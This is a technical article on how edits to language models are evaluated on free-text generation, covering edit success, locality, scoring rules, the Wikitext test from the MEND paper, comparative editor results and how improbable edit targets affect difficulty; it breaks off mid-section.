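# Evaluating model editing on open-ended text generation

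## What a model edit is and what a test of it must show

Model editing changes one fact or behaviour in a trained language model without retraining the model. Each such change, called a model edit, should alter the output on that fact or behaviour and leave everything else alone. Edits are needed because language models make mistakes and go out of date. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model trained in 2019, which may still assign a higher probability to "Theresa May" than to "Boris Johnson" when asked who the prime minister of the UK is. Retraining a large model to correct one name is very expensive, and a little extra training on the correction alone tends to disturb other answers.

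If a model picks from a fixed list of labels, checking whether an edit worked is about as easy as asking the question again and reading the answer. Most language models in use today write free text, which is harder to check. After an edit, such a model can give the new answer to one question and the old answer to the next, or give the new answer and then continue into nonsense. Most of the evidence on these failures comes from open models of up to about 8 billion parameters (the trained numbers, also called weights, that determine a model's output). The failure rates may not carry over to larger commercial models.

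### How a GPT-style model produces text

GPT-style models are autoregressive: they write one token at a time, each conditioned on the tokens before it. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole output $y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$ after a prompt $x$ then follows from the product rule:

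$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

As an example with invented numbers, suppose each name is one token and the prompt is "The prime minister of the UK is". The unedited model gives "Theresa" a probability of 0.60 and "Boris" 0.02. After "Boris", it gives "Johnson" a probability of 0.90, so the probability of "Boris Johnson" is 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.018.

These probabilities do not yet settle what the model writes. That depends on the decoding rule. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so here it starts with "Theresa". Sampling draws the next token at random from the model's distribution, so "Boris" turns up about once in fifty tries. Now suppose an edit raises "Boris" to 0.70. Greedy decoding produces the new name every time, while sampling still produces some other first token in 30 draws out of 100. The same edit looks perfect under one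 rule and leaky under the other, so a success rate means little unless the tester also states the decoding rule. (Beam search is a third option. It keeps several candidate continuations alive at once and returns the one with the highest total probability among them.)

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a given text. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, and perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal per token:

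$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

In the example, "Boris" has a surprisal of 3.91 and "Johnson" 0.11 (using natural logarithms), which gives a perplexity of about 7.5. The model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven or eight equally likely tokens at each step. If the edit also raises the probability of "Johnson" to 0.95, the perplexity falls to about 1.2. Almost all of the original surprisal comes from the first token. This affects scoring because under teacher forcing, where the tester supplies the correct earlier tokens, even the unedited model gets "Johnson" right.

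### The editing problem and its three requirements

An editor takes a trained model, an edit prompt and an edit target, and returns a changed model. In the running example, the edit prompt is "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" and the edit target is "Boris Johnson". To judge the result, Mitchell and colleagues also use equivalent prompts, which are rewordings of the edit prompt, such as "Who is the UK PM?", and unrelated prompts, which have nothing to do with the edited fact, such as "What team does Messi play for?"

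Each kind of prompt comes with its own requirement:

- **Reliability:** the edited model gives the target on the edit prompt itself.
- **Generalisation:** it also gives the target on the equivalent prompts.
- **Locality:** its outputs on the unrelated prompts stay as they were. Some papers call this specificity.

Mitchell and colleagues combine reliability and generalisation into one number, edit success, the average accuracy over the edit prompt and its equivalents. According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), these three properties are the ones the literature has traditionally evaluated.

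Locality asks for the old output, whether or not the old output was true. De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, defend this choice on practical grounds: a company may have analysed and tested a model's predictions at length, and it wants those predictions to stay put. They would preserve the probabilities too, since other software may rely on them. A natural measure is therefore the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model's distribution $p$ and the edited model's distribution $q$ on an unrelated prompt,

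$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid x) \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)},$$

which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they part.

Real outputs show that an edit can meet one requirement and fail another. Mitchell and colleagues edited T5-small, a question-answering model that answers in text, though it is not GPT-style. After the edit on the UK question, the model also answered "Who is the UK PM?" with Boris Johnson, although the editor had not been given that wording. When they changed the president of Mexico to Andrés Manuel López Obrador, however, the model also named him as vice president. In a larger T5 model, they corrected the maker of the Astra car to Opel. The model still named Ford as the maker of the Mustang and Jeep as the maker of the Wrangler, but it now named Opel for the F-150 and the Golf too.

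A randomly chosen question about football would not have caught any of this, so *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma et al., 2022) tests specificity on close neighbours of the edited fact. After an edit that makes baseball Michael Jordan's sport, the test questions are about Kobe Bryant and Magic Johnson. The paper also requires fluency, which only makes sense for a model that writes text. A response of "baseball baseball baseball baseball" counts as a failure even though it contains the target.

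### How the main kinds of editor work

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, sort editors into four families.

Fine-tuning is the simplest editing method. It trains the model on the edit prompt and target in the ordinary way until the target becomes the more likely output, sometimes with a limit on how much the weights can change.

Learned editors are separate networks trained beforehand to make edits. KnowledgeEditor (KE), from De Cao and colleagues, takes the prompt, the old answer and the new answer as input and predicts a change to the model's weights. MEND, from Mitchell and colleagues, takes the weight change that one step of fine-tuning would make and converts it into a more targeted one.

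Locate-then-edit methods start from a theory of where the model stores a fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) traced factual recall to feed-forward layers in the middle of the network, which seem to work as a lookup table from a subject to its properties. The paper's method, ROME, makes a small algebraic change to one of these layers so that the subject retrieves the new fact. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once. AlphaEdit restricts the change to directions that should not affect the model's other stored facts.

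Memory-based methods such as GRACE and WISE leave the original weights unchanged and store the new knowledge in components added to the model.

The choice of editor limits which edits a tester can request. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit require each fact as a subject, relation and object, such as (UK, prime minister, Boris Johnson). *EvoEdit* (2025) deals with edit requests written as free text, so it had to reduce each request to such triplets before running these methods for comparison.

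### Why a label is easier to test than a text

De Cao and colleagues tested the same editors on both kinds of output, using a fact-checker that labels claims true or false and a model that answers questions in text. An edit to a fact-checker might make it accept the claim "Nepal borders France". The tester then only has to read the labels for that claim, a paraphrase ("Nepal is bordered by France") and some unrelated claims, which takes no interpretation.

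The text model was more fragile. Fine-tuning all layers produced the desired change every time on both tasks, but the fact-checker kept 87% of its other answers and the question-answerer only 68%. Fine-tuning with a limit on how far the weights could move succeeded on every fact-checking edit and on about 81% of the question-answering edits. De Cao and colleagues attribute the gap to the decision rule. A classifier's probability can change a lot without crossing the boundary at 0.5, whereas a slight shift in the weights can reorder the candidates in a beam search and change the whole answer. This explanation is plausible, although the two tasks also used different models and datasets, so the comparison does not isolate the output format. It also implies that a test of labels can miss damage, such as when an edit lowers the probability of "true" on an unrelated claim from 0.95 to 0.55 without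 changing the label.

The KL divergence is harder to compute for models that generate text. For a true-or-false model it has two terms, and Mitchell and colleagues compute it exactly. For a generator it is a sum over every possible output, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ different outputs of ten tokens. They therefore approximate it by comparing the two models' next-token distributions only along one reference text.

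Many of those outputs would be right and many would be wrong, and simple string matching does not reliably tell them apart. For the question about the UK, "Johnson" is an acceptable answer, and so is "It is Boris Johnson, who succeeded Theresa May", even though it contains the old answer. "Theresa May, whom Boris Johnson hopes to replace" is a failure, even though it contains the target. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) limits this problem by generating only as many tokens as the longer of the old and new answers and searching that short string for both. As a result, the test does not cover anything the model would have written afterwards.

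An edited model can state the new fact and then contradict it later in the same text. In *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024) used edited models to generate whole paragraphs. One model attributed the iPod to Nintendo, as the edit required, and then to Apple in the next sentence. The researchers found this example by reading the lowest-rated passages, so it shows that such contradictions occur but not how often.

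An edited model can also produce inconsistent text from one prompt to another. Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, to make Pierre Curie's field medicine. After an edit with KE, the model continued the prompt "Pierre Curie often collaborated with" with a passage about his books on medicine, which soon collapsed into repetitions of the word "medicine". It continued "My favorite scientist is Pierre Curie" with the discovery of polonium. After an edit with ROME, the model described him as working in medicine on both prompts. A test with only one of the two prompts might not have shown this difference between the editors.

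The tester must also decide where an answer ends. Unlike a classifier's label, generated text continues until the model emits a stop signal or the tester cuts it off. Yang and colleagues let edited models run to a natural stop and found that they often kept writing after the right answer. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" three times in a row. Asked when April Fools' Day ends, another gave the target, "April 1st", but went on in the same sentence to give noon on April 2nd. Both outputs count as successes if the tester cuts them off at the length of the target.

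### What a tester has to decide

Anyone testing edits to a text generator must choose the edits before scoring anything. An edit proves little if the model would often have written the target anyway. This is almost unavoidable with a true-or-false model. Mitchell and colleagues set the target labels by a fair coin toss, so about half of them should match what the model already outputs. Free text allows much harder targets, and their difficulty can be measured by pre-edit surprisal, the negative log probability of the whole target before the edit. For "Boris Johnson" in the invented example, it is about 4.0.

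Yang and colleagues divide the scoring of short answers into four choices: whether the prompt is the bare question or includes instructions, whether the model continues from its own tokens or from the correct ones, where the output stops, and what counts as a match. Short answers have dominated the field, and *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) reports that the typical edit target is fewer than five tokens. Open-ended generation, which has no fixed set of answers or fixed length, needs its own scoring because short-answer tests predict it poorly. Rosati and colleagues found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.17 between short-answer scores and how well a long passage reflected the edit.

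The tester must also decide how much the test prompts should differ from the edit prompt. Mitchell and colleagues point out that paraphrases do not show whether a model can use the new fact, and suggest asking questions that depend on it, such as whether Boris Johnson is a private citizen. Even a small change of format can expose a weak edit. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) turned edited facts into true-or-false questions, and every method it tested did much worse on these than on questions whose expected answer was the edit target itself.

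Edits to behaviour are difficult to test for a different reason. An edit that should make a model write toxic text less often has no single correct output, so the tester has to measure how often toxic text appears over many prompts or samples. For every kind of edit, the tester also has to choose where to look for damage in the rest of the model's writing. Random unrelated prompts are the easiest choice, but the Opel edit would probably have passed nearly all of them.

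## The first free-text test of edits to GPT-style models

De Cao and colleagues tested their editors on a fact-checker and a question-answering model, neither of which is GPT-style. Mitchell and colleagues kept both tests and added a third, Wikitext generation, for models that continue a given text. This 2021 test appears to be the first to check edits to GPT-style models on free text. The largest model in it, GPT-J, has 6 billion parameters and was then one of the largest publicly available GPT-style models.

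### How the test works

The dataset contains about 68,000 edits. Each edit prompt is a passage from Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and each edit target is a ten-token continuation of that passage. Mitchell and colleagues sampled the targets from distilGPT-2, a small, 82-million-parameter relative of GPT-2. The continuations are plausible but need not be true. The researchers accepted this because they wanted targets that had the same form as those of real edits. For the same reason, an edit in their question-answering test can change Ursula K. Le Guin's birthplace from Berkeley to Addis Ababa.

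One passage in the training data is about Saprang, an army officer. Its first sentence describes him as a contender to lead the army. The second covers his demotion in September 2007 and breaks off just before naming the post given to his rival. The edit target is "Deputy Attorney General. Later, he was replaced". Only the first three words answer a factual question. The rest starts a new sentence, which is cut off after the tenth token of the target.

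*MEND* (Mitchell, 2022) creates equivalent prompts by removing up to half of the passage's tokens from the beginning and keeping the target unchanged. In the example, the shortened prompt starts at the second sentence and refers to Saprang only as "he". The released code chooses the length of the cut at random between zero and half the prompt, so on average three quarters of the passage remains.

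Mitchell and colleagues drew the unrelated text from other Wikitext passages for a distilGPT-2 already fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. For GPT-Neo and GPT-J, they used OpenWebText, a collection of web pages closer to those models' training data. The code uses OpenWebText by default, and Mitchell's command for distilGPT-2 turns it off.

### How an edit earns its score

Mitchell and colleagues define edit success as

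$$\mathrm{ES} = \mathbb{E}_{(x', y') \sim N(x_e, y_e) \cup \{(x_e, y_e)\}} \; \mathbb{1}\left\{\arg\max_y \, p_{\theta_e}(y \mid x') = y'\right\}.$$

Here $x_e$ and $y_e$ are the edit prompt and target, $N(x_e, y_e)$ is the set of equivalent prompts with their targets, and $\theta_e$ are the edited weights. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the model's top output equals the target and 0 otherwise. For Wikitext, $y'$ is always the original ten tokens.

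The formula leaves open how to compare two ten-token strings. A tester could give partial credit for each matching token or demand all ten, and could let the model write freely or supply the correct earlier tokens. The repository settles both points. Mitchell uses teacher forcing and requires every token to match:

$$\text{success} = \prod_{t=1}^{10} \mathbb{1}\left\{\arg\max_v \, p_{\theta_e}(v \mid x', y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) = y_t\right\}.$$

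Under this rule, teacher forcing gives the same result as greedy decoding. If the model's top choice for the first token is correct, greedy decoding would have written it too, so the second prediction starts from the same text in both cases, and so on up to the tenth. Teacher forcing usually makes a test easier because the model never has to recover from its own mistakes, but here one wrong token fails the edit either way. The score is therefore the share of edits after which greedy decoding would reproduce the target exactly, even though the code never generates any text.

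Partial credit would have produced very different scores. If each of the ten tokens had an independent 90% chance of matching, the average score per token would be 0.90, but all ten would match only 35% of the time.

Mitchell's code also departs from the formula, which averages over the edit prompt and its equivalents. The code scores each edit on a single randomly shortened prompt, which is the full edit prompt only when the random cut is zero. The reported edit success is therefore almost entirely a measure of generalisation, and a low value does not show that the edit failed on its own prompt.

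For locality, Mitchell and colleagues report drawdown, here the rise in perplexity on the unrelated text:

$$\mathrm{DD} = \exp(\bar{s}_{\text{after}}) - \exp(\bar{s}_{\text{before}}),$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average surprisal per token. The code applies one edit at a time and pools the surprisals over all edits before taking the exponential. This pooling can hide rare disasters. Suppose a model starts at a perplexity of 20, and one edit in a hundred nearly triples it while the other 99 do no harm. The drawdown is then only about 0.2. The published tables also leave out the starting perplexity, so a rise of 0.1 on one model is hard to compare with a rise of 0.1 on another.

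### Results on the larger models

Mitchell and colleagues compared four editors on GPT-Neo and GPT-J: MEND, KE, plain fine-tuning, and fine-tuning with a KL penalty, which penalizes changes to the model's predictions on unrelated text.

| Editor | GPT-Neo (2.7B), edit success | GPT-Neo, perplexity rise | GPT-J (6B), edit success | GPT-J, perplexity rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.55 | 0.195 | 0.80 | 0.125 |
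| Fine-tuning with KL penalty | 0.40 | 0.026 | 0.36 | 0.109 |
| KE | 0.00 | 0.137 | 0.01 | 0.068 |
| MEND | 0.81 | 0.057 | 0.88 | 0.031 |

MEND had the highest edit success on both models. Its lead over plain fine-tuning on GPT-J was modest, but fine-tuning raised perplexity four times as much. Adding a KL penalty to fine-tuning reduced the rise in perplexity, but far fewer edits succeeded. KE raised perplexity somewhat, and almost none of its edits succeeded.

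The comparison somewhat favours MEND. Learned editors train on thousands of example edits before the test, and MEND is trained to make the target likely on an equivalent prompt, which for Wikitext is a prompt shortened by the same rule as in the test. Fine-tuning uses only the full passage and the target. It also stops as soon as every target token is the model's top choice on the full passage, or after 100 steps. A target that is only just the top choice may well lose that place when half of the passage is removed. Mitchell and colleagues also report all their scores on the validation data, and they used part of that data to decide when to stop training the learned editors. This could raise MEND's scores slightly, but KE had the same advantages and still failed.

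KE also failed on question answering with models of this size. On two large T5 models, with 2.8 and 11 billion parameters, KE scored 0.03 and 0.04, while MEND scored 0.88 and 0.89. The GPT-J result alone is therefore little evidence about whether long continuations are harder to edit than short answers.

### The same editors on labels, answers and continuations

The small models allow a better comparison because KE worked there on both older tests. These are FEVER, a fact-checking dataset with true-or-false labels, and zsRE, a question-answering dataset with short text answers. The table also includes Editable Neural Networks (ENN), which trains the model in advance so that a single fine-tuning step can edit it. ENN needed too much memory for the larger models.

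| Editor | FEVER (BERT-base, 110M), edit success | zsRE (BART-base, 139M), edit success | Wikitext (distilGPT-2, 82M), edit success | Wikitext, perplexity rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.938 |
| Fine-tuning with KL penalty | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.059 |
| ENN | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.094 |
| KE | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.595 |
| MEND | >0.99 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.225 |

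KE looks nearly as good as MEND on FEVER but succeeds about a quarter of the time on Wikitext, a weakness that testing on fact-checking alone would not have revealed. However, the columns differ in model and architecture as well as task, and BERT-base, the model used for FEVER, does not generate text.

The scores also have different baselines. An editor that did nothing would score about 0.5 on FEVER, because about half of the targets match the label the model already gives. On Wikitext it would score close to zero, because the base model's greedy output matches the target in under 1% of cases. Relative to these baselines, fine-tuning made about half of the possible improvement on FEVER and a little under 30% on Wikitext, a smaller gap than the one between its raw scores of 0.76 and 0.29. KE's share of the possible improvement still drops substantially, from about 90% on FEVER to about 25%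 on Wikitext.

Text output in itself does not explain the drop either, since fine-tuning and KE both did very well on zsRE, where the output is also text. Wikitext differs in the length of its prompts and targets. The all-or-nothing scoring rule accounts for some of the difference. If KE's errors were independent from token to token, its score of 0.25 would correspond to about 87% of tokens correct, and the same per-token accuracy would give 0.66 on a three-token answer. Real errors tend to cluster, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests the scoring rule alone does not explain a fall from 0.98.

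Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which Mitchell and colleagues removed parts of MEND and repeated both text tests. MEND normally rescales its inputs, which can differ in size by several orders of magnitude. Without this step, edit success fell to 0.02 on Wikitext but was still 0.97 on zsRE, so the step would have looked almost unnecessary on zsRE alone. MEND also normally starts training in a state that passes the ordinary fine-tuning update through unchanged. With a random start instead, it scored 0.94 on zsRE and 0.27 on Wikitext. The edited model was the same in every run of a given test, so a difference between models cannot account for these losses.

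The pattern is less clear in the larger models. When the researchers had MEND edit attention layers instead of feed-forward layers in these models, edit success fell by 0.08 on GPT-Neo and 0.34 on GPT-J, and by 0.25 on the smaller T5 model and 0.11 on the larger one. A change to an editor can therefore reduce edit success on short answers too, sometimes by more than on Wikitext.

### Why KE might fail on ten tokens

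Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a ten-token target contains more information than KE can put into an edit. Their argument is about the rank of a matrix, roughly the number of independent directions in which it can act. A rank-1 change to a weight matrix has the form $ab^\top$, where $a$ and $b$ are vectors. When a vector $h$ enters the layer, the change adds

$$(ab^\top)h = a\,(b \cdot h)$$

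to the output. Whatever the input, the addition points along $a$, and only its size varies. To write ten different tokens in a row, the model probably needs pushes in several directions.

MEND gets these from the ordinary fine-tuning update, which is a sum of rank-1 terms, one for each token position. It transforms every term separately and adds up the results, so the final edit has a rank of around ten or even a hundred. KE reads the edit as text and produces one rank-1 mask $M$ and one rank-1 offset $B$ for each weight matrix, however long the target is:

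$$W' = W - \alpha\,(M \odot \nabla W) + B,$$

where $\nabla W$ is the fine-tuning gradient, $\alpha$ is a scaling factor and $\odot$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry.

The hypothesis needs qualifying, because KE's total change to the weights need not have rank 1. Multiplying the gradient by a rank-1 mask only rescales its rows and columns, which leaves most of its rank intact. But KE must apply the same rescaling to every token's contribution, whereas MEND can treat each token differently. This restriction could still explain the failure on Wikitext, but the researchers did not test it by giving KE a mask of higher rank.

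Other results point to additional causes. KE scored near zero on the large T5 models even though the questions had short answers, so target length cannot be the whole problem. MEND without input rescaling kept its high rank and failed on Wikitext even more completely than KE did.

A change in input format, visible in the repository, may also have contributed to KE's drop from 0.98 to 0.25. For FEVER and zsRE, Mitchell and colleagues give KE the old output, the new output and the prompt, separated by markers. For Wikitext, they give it the passage and its new continuation as one unbroken text, without the old output or any sign of where the target begins. They mention the choice of input format as a general difficulty for KE. Since the format changed along with the task, the drop does not isolate the effect of a longer target.

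### A lookup table that passes the easier tests

An appendix to the paper describes an editor that does little more than look up a stored answer. It stores the target along with $z_e$, the average of the model's final-layer activations over all the tokens in the edit prompt. For a new prompt, it computes the same kind of average, $z$. If the distance $\lVert z - z_e \rVert_2$ is less than a threshold $\epsilon$, the editor returns the stored target. Otherwise the model answers as usual.

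Mitchell and colleagues set $\epsilon$ for each task so that the cache damaged unrelated outputs about as much as MEND did. The cache scored 0.96 on FEVER and above 0.99 on zsRE, similar to the learned editors. It scored 0.32 on a harder version of zsRE, where MEND scored 0.66, and 0.001 on Wikitext.

This happens because the prompts differ. A zsRE question typically has one subject and one relation, and a rephrased question keeps both, so their averages stay close. Wikitext passages are typically ten times as long and contain a lot of material unrelated to the target, so removing up to half of a passage can change its average a lot. During generation, the cache also has to recompute the average before every token, so it must match the passage ten times in a row.

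Doubling the threshold $\epsilon$ raised edit success on Wikitext only from 0.001 to 0.002, while the increase in perplexity grew from 0.211 to 2.770. The larger radius covered a great deal of unrelated text but almost none of the shortened prompts. The cache was sensitive to $\epsilon$ even on the short tasks, where doubling it lowered accuracy on unrelated inputs by more than 20 percentage points and halving it cut edit success to 0.70.

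A cache that looks up the nearest match can pass FEVER and zsRE, which is a serious weakness of those tests because the cache can only repeat a new fact. Wikitext screens out this shortcut by making the prompt hard to recognise, but it does not test whether the model can use the new fact.

### What the scores leave out

A model passes the Wikitext test by reproducing one exact string. If the edited model continued the Saprang passage with "the post of Deputy Attorney General", it would fail at the first token despite giving the same information. It would also fail if it named the right post and then wrote "He was later replaced". For an edit meant to install a fact, neither output should count as a failure. Later scoring rules for short answers avoid some of these scoring errors.

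The shortened prompts are also much closer to the original than a paraphrase would be, because they keep at least the second half of the passage word for word, including everything just before the target. An editor that tied the target to the last few words, such as "was promoted to", could score well without connecting it to Saprang or his rival. The edited model might then give the same post to other people in other articles, but tests on randomly drawn passages would rarely reveal this. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that their unrelated examples are not challenging enough to prevent such overreach, and they call shortening the prompts a heuristic.

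Like paraphrases, shortened prompts do not test the implications of an edit. Such a test would be hard to add with Wikitext, because many of the targets do not contain a clear fact to reason from. A tester could ask which post the rival received, but in "Later, he was replaced" it is unclear even who was replaced.

Scoring also ends at the tenth token, often mid-sentence, so an edited model that then finishes the sentence sensibly gets the same score as one that then repeats the target over and over.

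## Choosing edit targets the model would rarely generate

An edit proves little if the model would have written the target anyway, so testers look for targets that the unedited model rarely produces. The Wikitext targets meet this condition, with a greedy match rate below 1%, which Mitchell and colleagues report only in a footnote.

Yang and colleagues meet the condition by editing only the questions that each model first got wrong. Their dataset, QAEdit, contains 19,249 questions from three existing question-answering datasets. One question is "To whom was Grete Stern married?", with the target "Horacio Coppola". Filtering left 12,715 questions for Llama-2-7b-chat, 10,213 for Mistral-7b and 10,467 for Llama-3-8b. The models had answered between 34% and 47% of the questions correctly, so an editor that did nothing would have scored that much on the full set. One drawback is that each model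 is tested on a different set of questions. Mistral-7b's are probably harder on average, because it answered the most correctly at the start.

Benchmarks often test only changes that the model already rated as likely, which makes editing look easier than it is, according to a 2021 observation by Hase and co-authors that Meng and colleagues cite. In the question-answering dataset zsRE, for example, the alternative answers came from the top-ranked predictions of a BART-base model trained on zsRE questions. Mitchell and colleagues then edited a BART-base model trained on the same task, so many of the targets were probably near the top of that model's list already. This may help explain why all five editors scored between 0.89 and 0.99. CounterFact, the dataset that Meng and colleagues built to test ROME, uses false facts instead.

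Each of CounterFact's 21,919 records starts from a true fact, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris. Meng and colleagues replace the object with another that occurs with the same relation, in this case another city. The false object therefore has the right type, and it is usually a common name, because the dataset uses only 749 different objects. Each record also has two paraphrases of the edit prompt and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects, such as the Louvre, for which the old object is still correct.

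According to Meng and colleagues, the false objects start with low scores compared with the true ones. This holds on average, but even before editing, GPT-2 XL gave the false object the higher probability in 22.2% of cases, and GPT-J did so in 16.3%. The average gap was also small, at 4.8 percentage points in GPT-2 XL and 7.2 in GPT-J, so the models likely gave both objects a low probability in many records. In those records, an edit adds an answer where the model had no strong prediction to replace.

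### Correcting for the unedited model's score

It is cleanest to drop the edits that the model already gets right. If a published result includes them, a reader can still correct it, provided the tester also scored the unedited model. With a score of $S_0$ before the edits and $S_1$ after them, the share of the possible gain is

$$\frac{S_1 - S_0}{1 - S_0}.$$

Suppose the unedited model scores 30% and an editor raises this to 88%. The editor made (0.88 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30) = 83% of the possible gain. This is a lower bound on its success rate on targets that were new to the model, because the edits may also have broken answers that were already right. If they broke a tenth of those answers, the editor must have succeeded on 87% of the new targets to reach 88% overall.

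In *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) report scores for the unedited model, which makes the correction possible. They applied 10,000 edits to GPT-J with several editors, including their own, JEEP, which changes both low and high layers of the network. Their zsRE targets are true answers, and the score is the share of target tokens that are the model's top choice. Multi-CounterFact, a version of CounterFact for editing many facts at once, has false targets, and an edit succeeds if the false answer becomes more probable than the true one.

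| Editor (GPT-J, 10,000 edits) | zsRE score | zsRE, share of possible gain | Multi-CounterFact score | Multi-CounterFact, share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 69.6% | 59% | 99.4% | 99% |
| MEND | 19.4% | −10% | 15.7% | 1% |
| ROME | 21.0% | −7% | 50.2% | 41% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 96% | 98.9% | 99% |
| JEEP | 98.4% | 98% | 99.8% | 100% |

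On zsRE, the model edited with MEND scored 19.4%, producing fewer of the target tokens than the unedited model in the first row. Without that row, MEND would appear to work about one time in five. Correcting for the unedited model's score matters much less for MEMIT and JEEP on this model, because their scores are close to the maximum.

Baselines also differ between models. LLaMA-7B scored 43.6% on the same zsRE questions before any edit, and newer models will often start higher because they answer more such questions correctly. Paraphrased prompts need their own baseline. On CounterFact, the unedited GPT-2 XL gave the false object a higher probability than the true one on 24.7% of paraphrases, slightly more than the 22.2% on the edit prompts. Correcting for LLaMA-7B's 42.6% baseline on zsRE paraphrases increases JEEP's lead over MEMIT from 3.7 points to 6.4.

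### Four properties of an unusual target

A target can be unusual in its exact wording, meaning, truth or style. These properties often occur together, but a target can have one without the others. For example, if Boris Johnson has just become prime minister of the UK and a slightly older model still answers "Theresa May", the target "Boris Johnson" is true but unusual for that model.

| Target | Rare exact string | Improbable meaning for this model | False claim | Foreign style |
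|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Theresa May" | No | No | Yes | No |
| "It is Theresa May, who has held the office since July 2016." | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| "THERESA MAY!!!" | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Boris Johnson" | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Length alone can make a string rare. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each have a joint probability of $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.001, even though each is a natural choice. Similarly, if each token of an ordinary ten-token continuation had an independent 60% chance of being the model's top choice, all ten would match in only 0.6% of cases. The match rate below 1% for the Wikitext targets therefore shows that the unedited model could not have passed the test, but the targets may still be ordinary text.

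To find out whether a meaning is improbable, a tester has to consider every wording of it. If $M$ is the set of all answers that name Boris Johnson as prime minister, the probability of the meaning is

$$p(M \mid x) = \sum_{y \in M} p(y \mid x).$$

Nobody can list all of these answers, but a tester can estimate their total probability by sampling answers from the unedited model and measuring the fraction that make the claim. Very rare claims require many samples. If the true probability is 0.001, a thousand samples will contain no example about 37% of the time.

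Whether an edit target is true does not determine how probable it is under the model. Mitchell and colleagues edited a T5 model that named Madonna as the artist who recorded *Thriller*, so the false answer was more probable than the true target, Michael Jackson. In most CounterFact records, the target is false and the model assigns a higher probability to the true answer. A tester who describes targets only as "counterfactual" therefore leaves out how improbable they were.

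An edit can look harder than it is when the target is written in a style the model rarely uses. A model may give a low probability to a bare name because it normally answers in full sentences, or to an American spelling because it writes British English. An editing method can greatly raise the probability of such a target by changing the style of the answer without changing which fact the model gives.

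### Why improbable targets are harder to reach

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the sum of them all. The sum cancels when one probability is divided by another, so for a target token with probability $p$ and logit $z_p$, and a rival with probability $q$ and logit $z_q$,

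$$\frac{q}{p} = e^{z_q - z_p}, \qquad z_q - z_p = \ln\frac{q}{p}.$$

If the target starts with probability $p$ and a rival with a higher probability $q$, an edit makes the target more likely than the rival only if it raises the target's logit by more than $\ln(q/p)$ relative to the rival's. If the target starts at 0.3 and the rival at 0.4, an increase of 0.3 is enough. If the target starts at 0.001 instead, the increase has to be about 6.0.

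Greedy decoding writes a longer target only if each of its tokens is the most probable at its position. In the earlier example of a ten-token string, each token has a probability slightly above 0.5, so no other token can be as probable, and greedy decoding already writes the string without an edit. Yet the string's total surprisal is about 6.9, the same as for the single token with probability 0.001. Total surprisal measures how often sampling would produce the target, but it is a weaker measure of how much an edit must change the model for greedy decoding to produce it.

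Sampling asks for more. To appear in 90% of samples, a token must reach a probability of 0.9, whatever its strongest rival was. If the other logits stay fixed, the required increase is the change in the token's log odds:

$$\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} - \ln\frac{0.001}{0.999} \approx 9.1.$$

A token that starts at 0.02 needs an increase of 6.1.

A larger change in the logits does not always require a proportionally larger change in the weights. Fine-tuning also partly compensates for a low starting probability. Its loss is the target's surprisal, whose slope with respect to the target's logit is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the target's current probability. At the first training step, this slope is almost twice as steep for a token at 0.001 as for one at 0.5. If training continues until the loss falls below a fixed threshold, targets that started out probable and improbable can end up with similar probabilities.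 If it stops after a fixed number of steps, the improbable ones are more likely to still have a loss above that threshold.

Shi and colleagues studied where in the network an improbable target becomes less likely than the true answer. They ran 10,000 Multi-CounterFact prompts through LLaMA-7B and measured the probability and rank of the first token of the true answer and of the false target at each layer. In the middle layers, both tokens rose sharply at the position where the model predicts the answer. They take this to mean that the model retrieves every candidate that fits the relation. In the early high layers, the true answer gained probability, while the false target dropped back in rank.

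False targets of the right type may therefore be easier to edit into a model. When the model completes a sentence about where the Eiffel Tower is, cities are already among the candidates, but sports probably are not. CounterFact contains only targets of the right type, so its results may understate how hard it is to edit in a target of the wrong type.

### How well pre-edit surprisal predicts the result

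Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024), in *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?*, tested directly whether improbable targets are harder to edit. Their measure of difficulty, which they call perplexingness, is the pre-edit surprisal of the new object $o^*$ given the subject $s$ and relation $r$:

$$\text{perplexingness} = -\log p_{\text{pre-edit}}(o^* \mid s, r).$$

Their measure of the result, ineffectiveness, is the same quantity after the edit:

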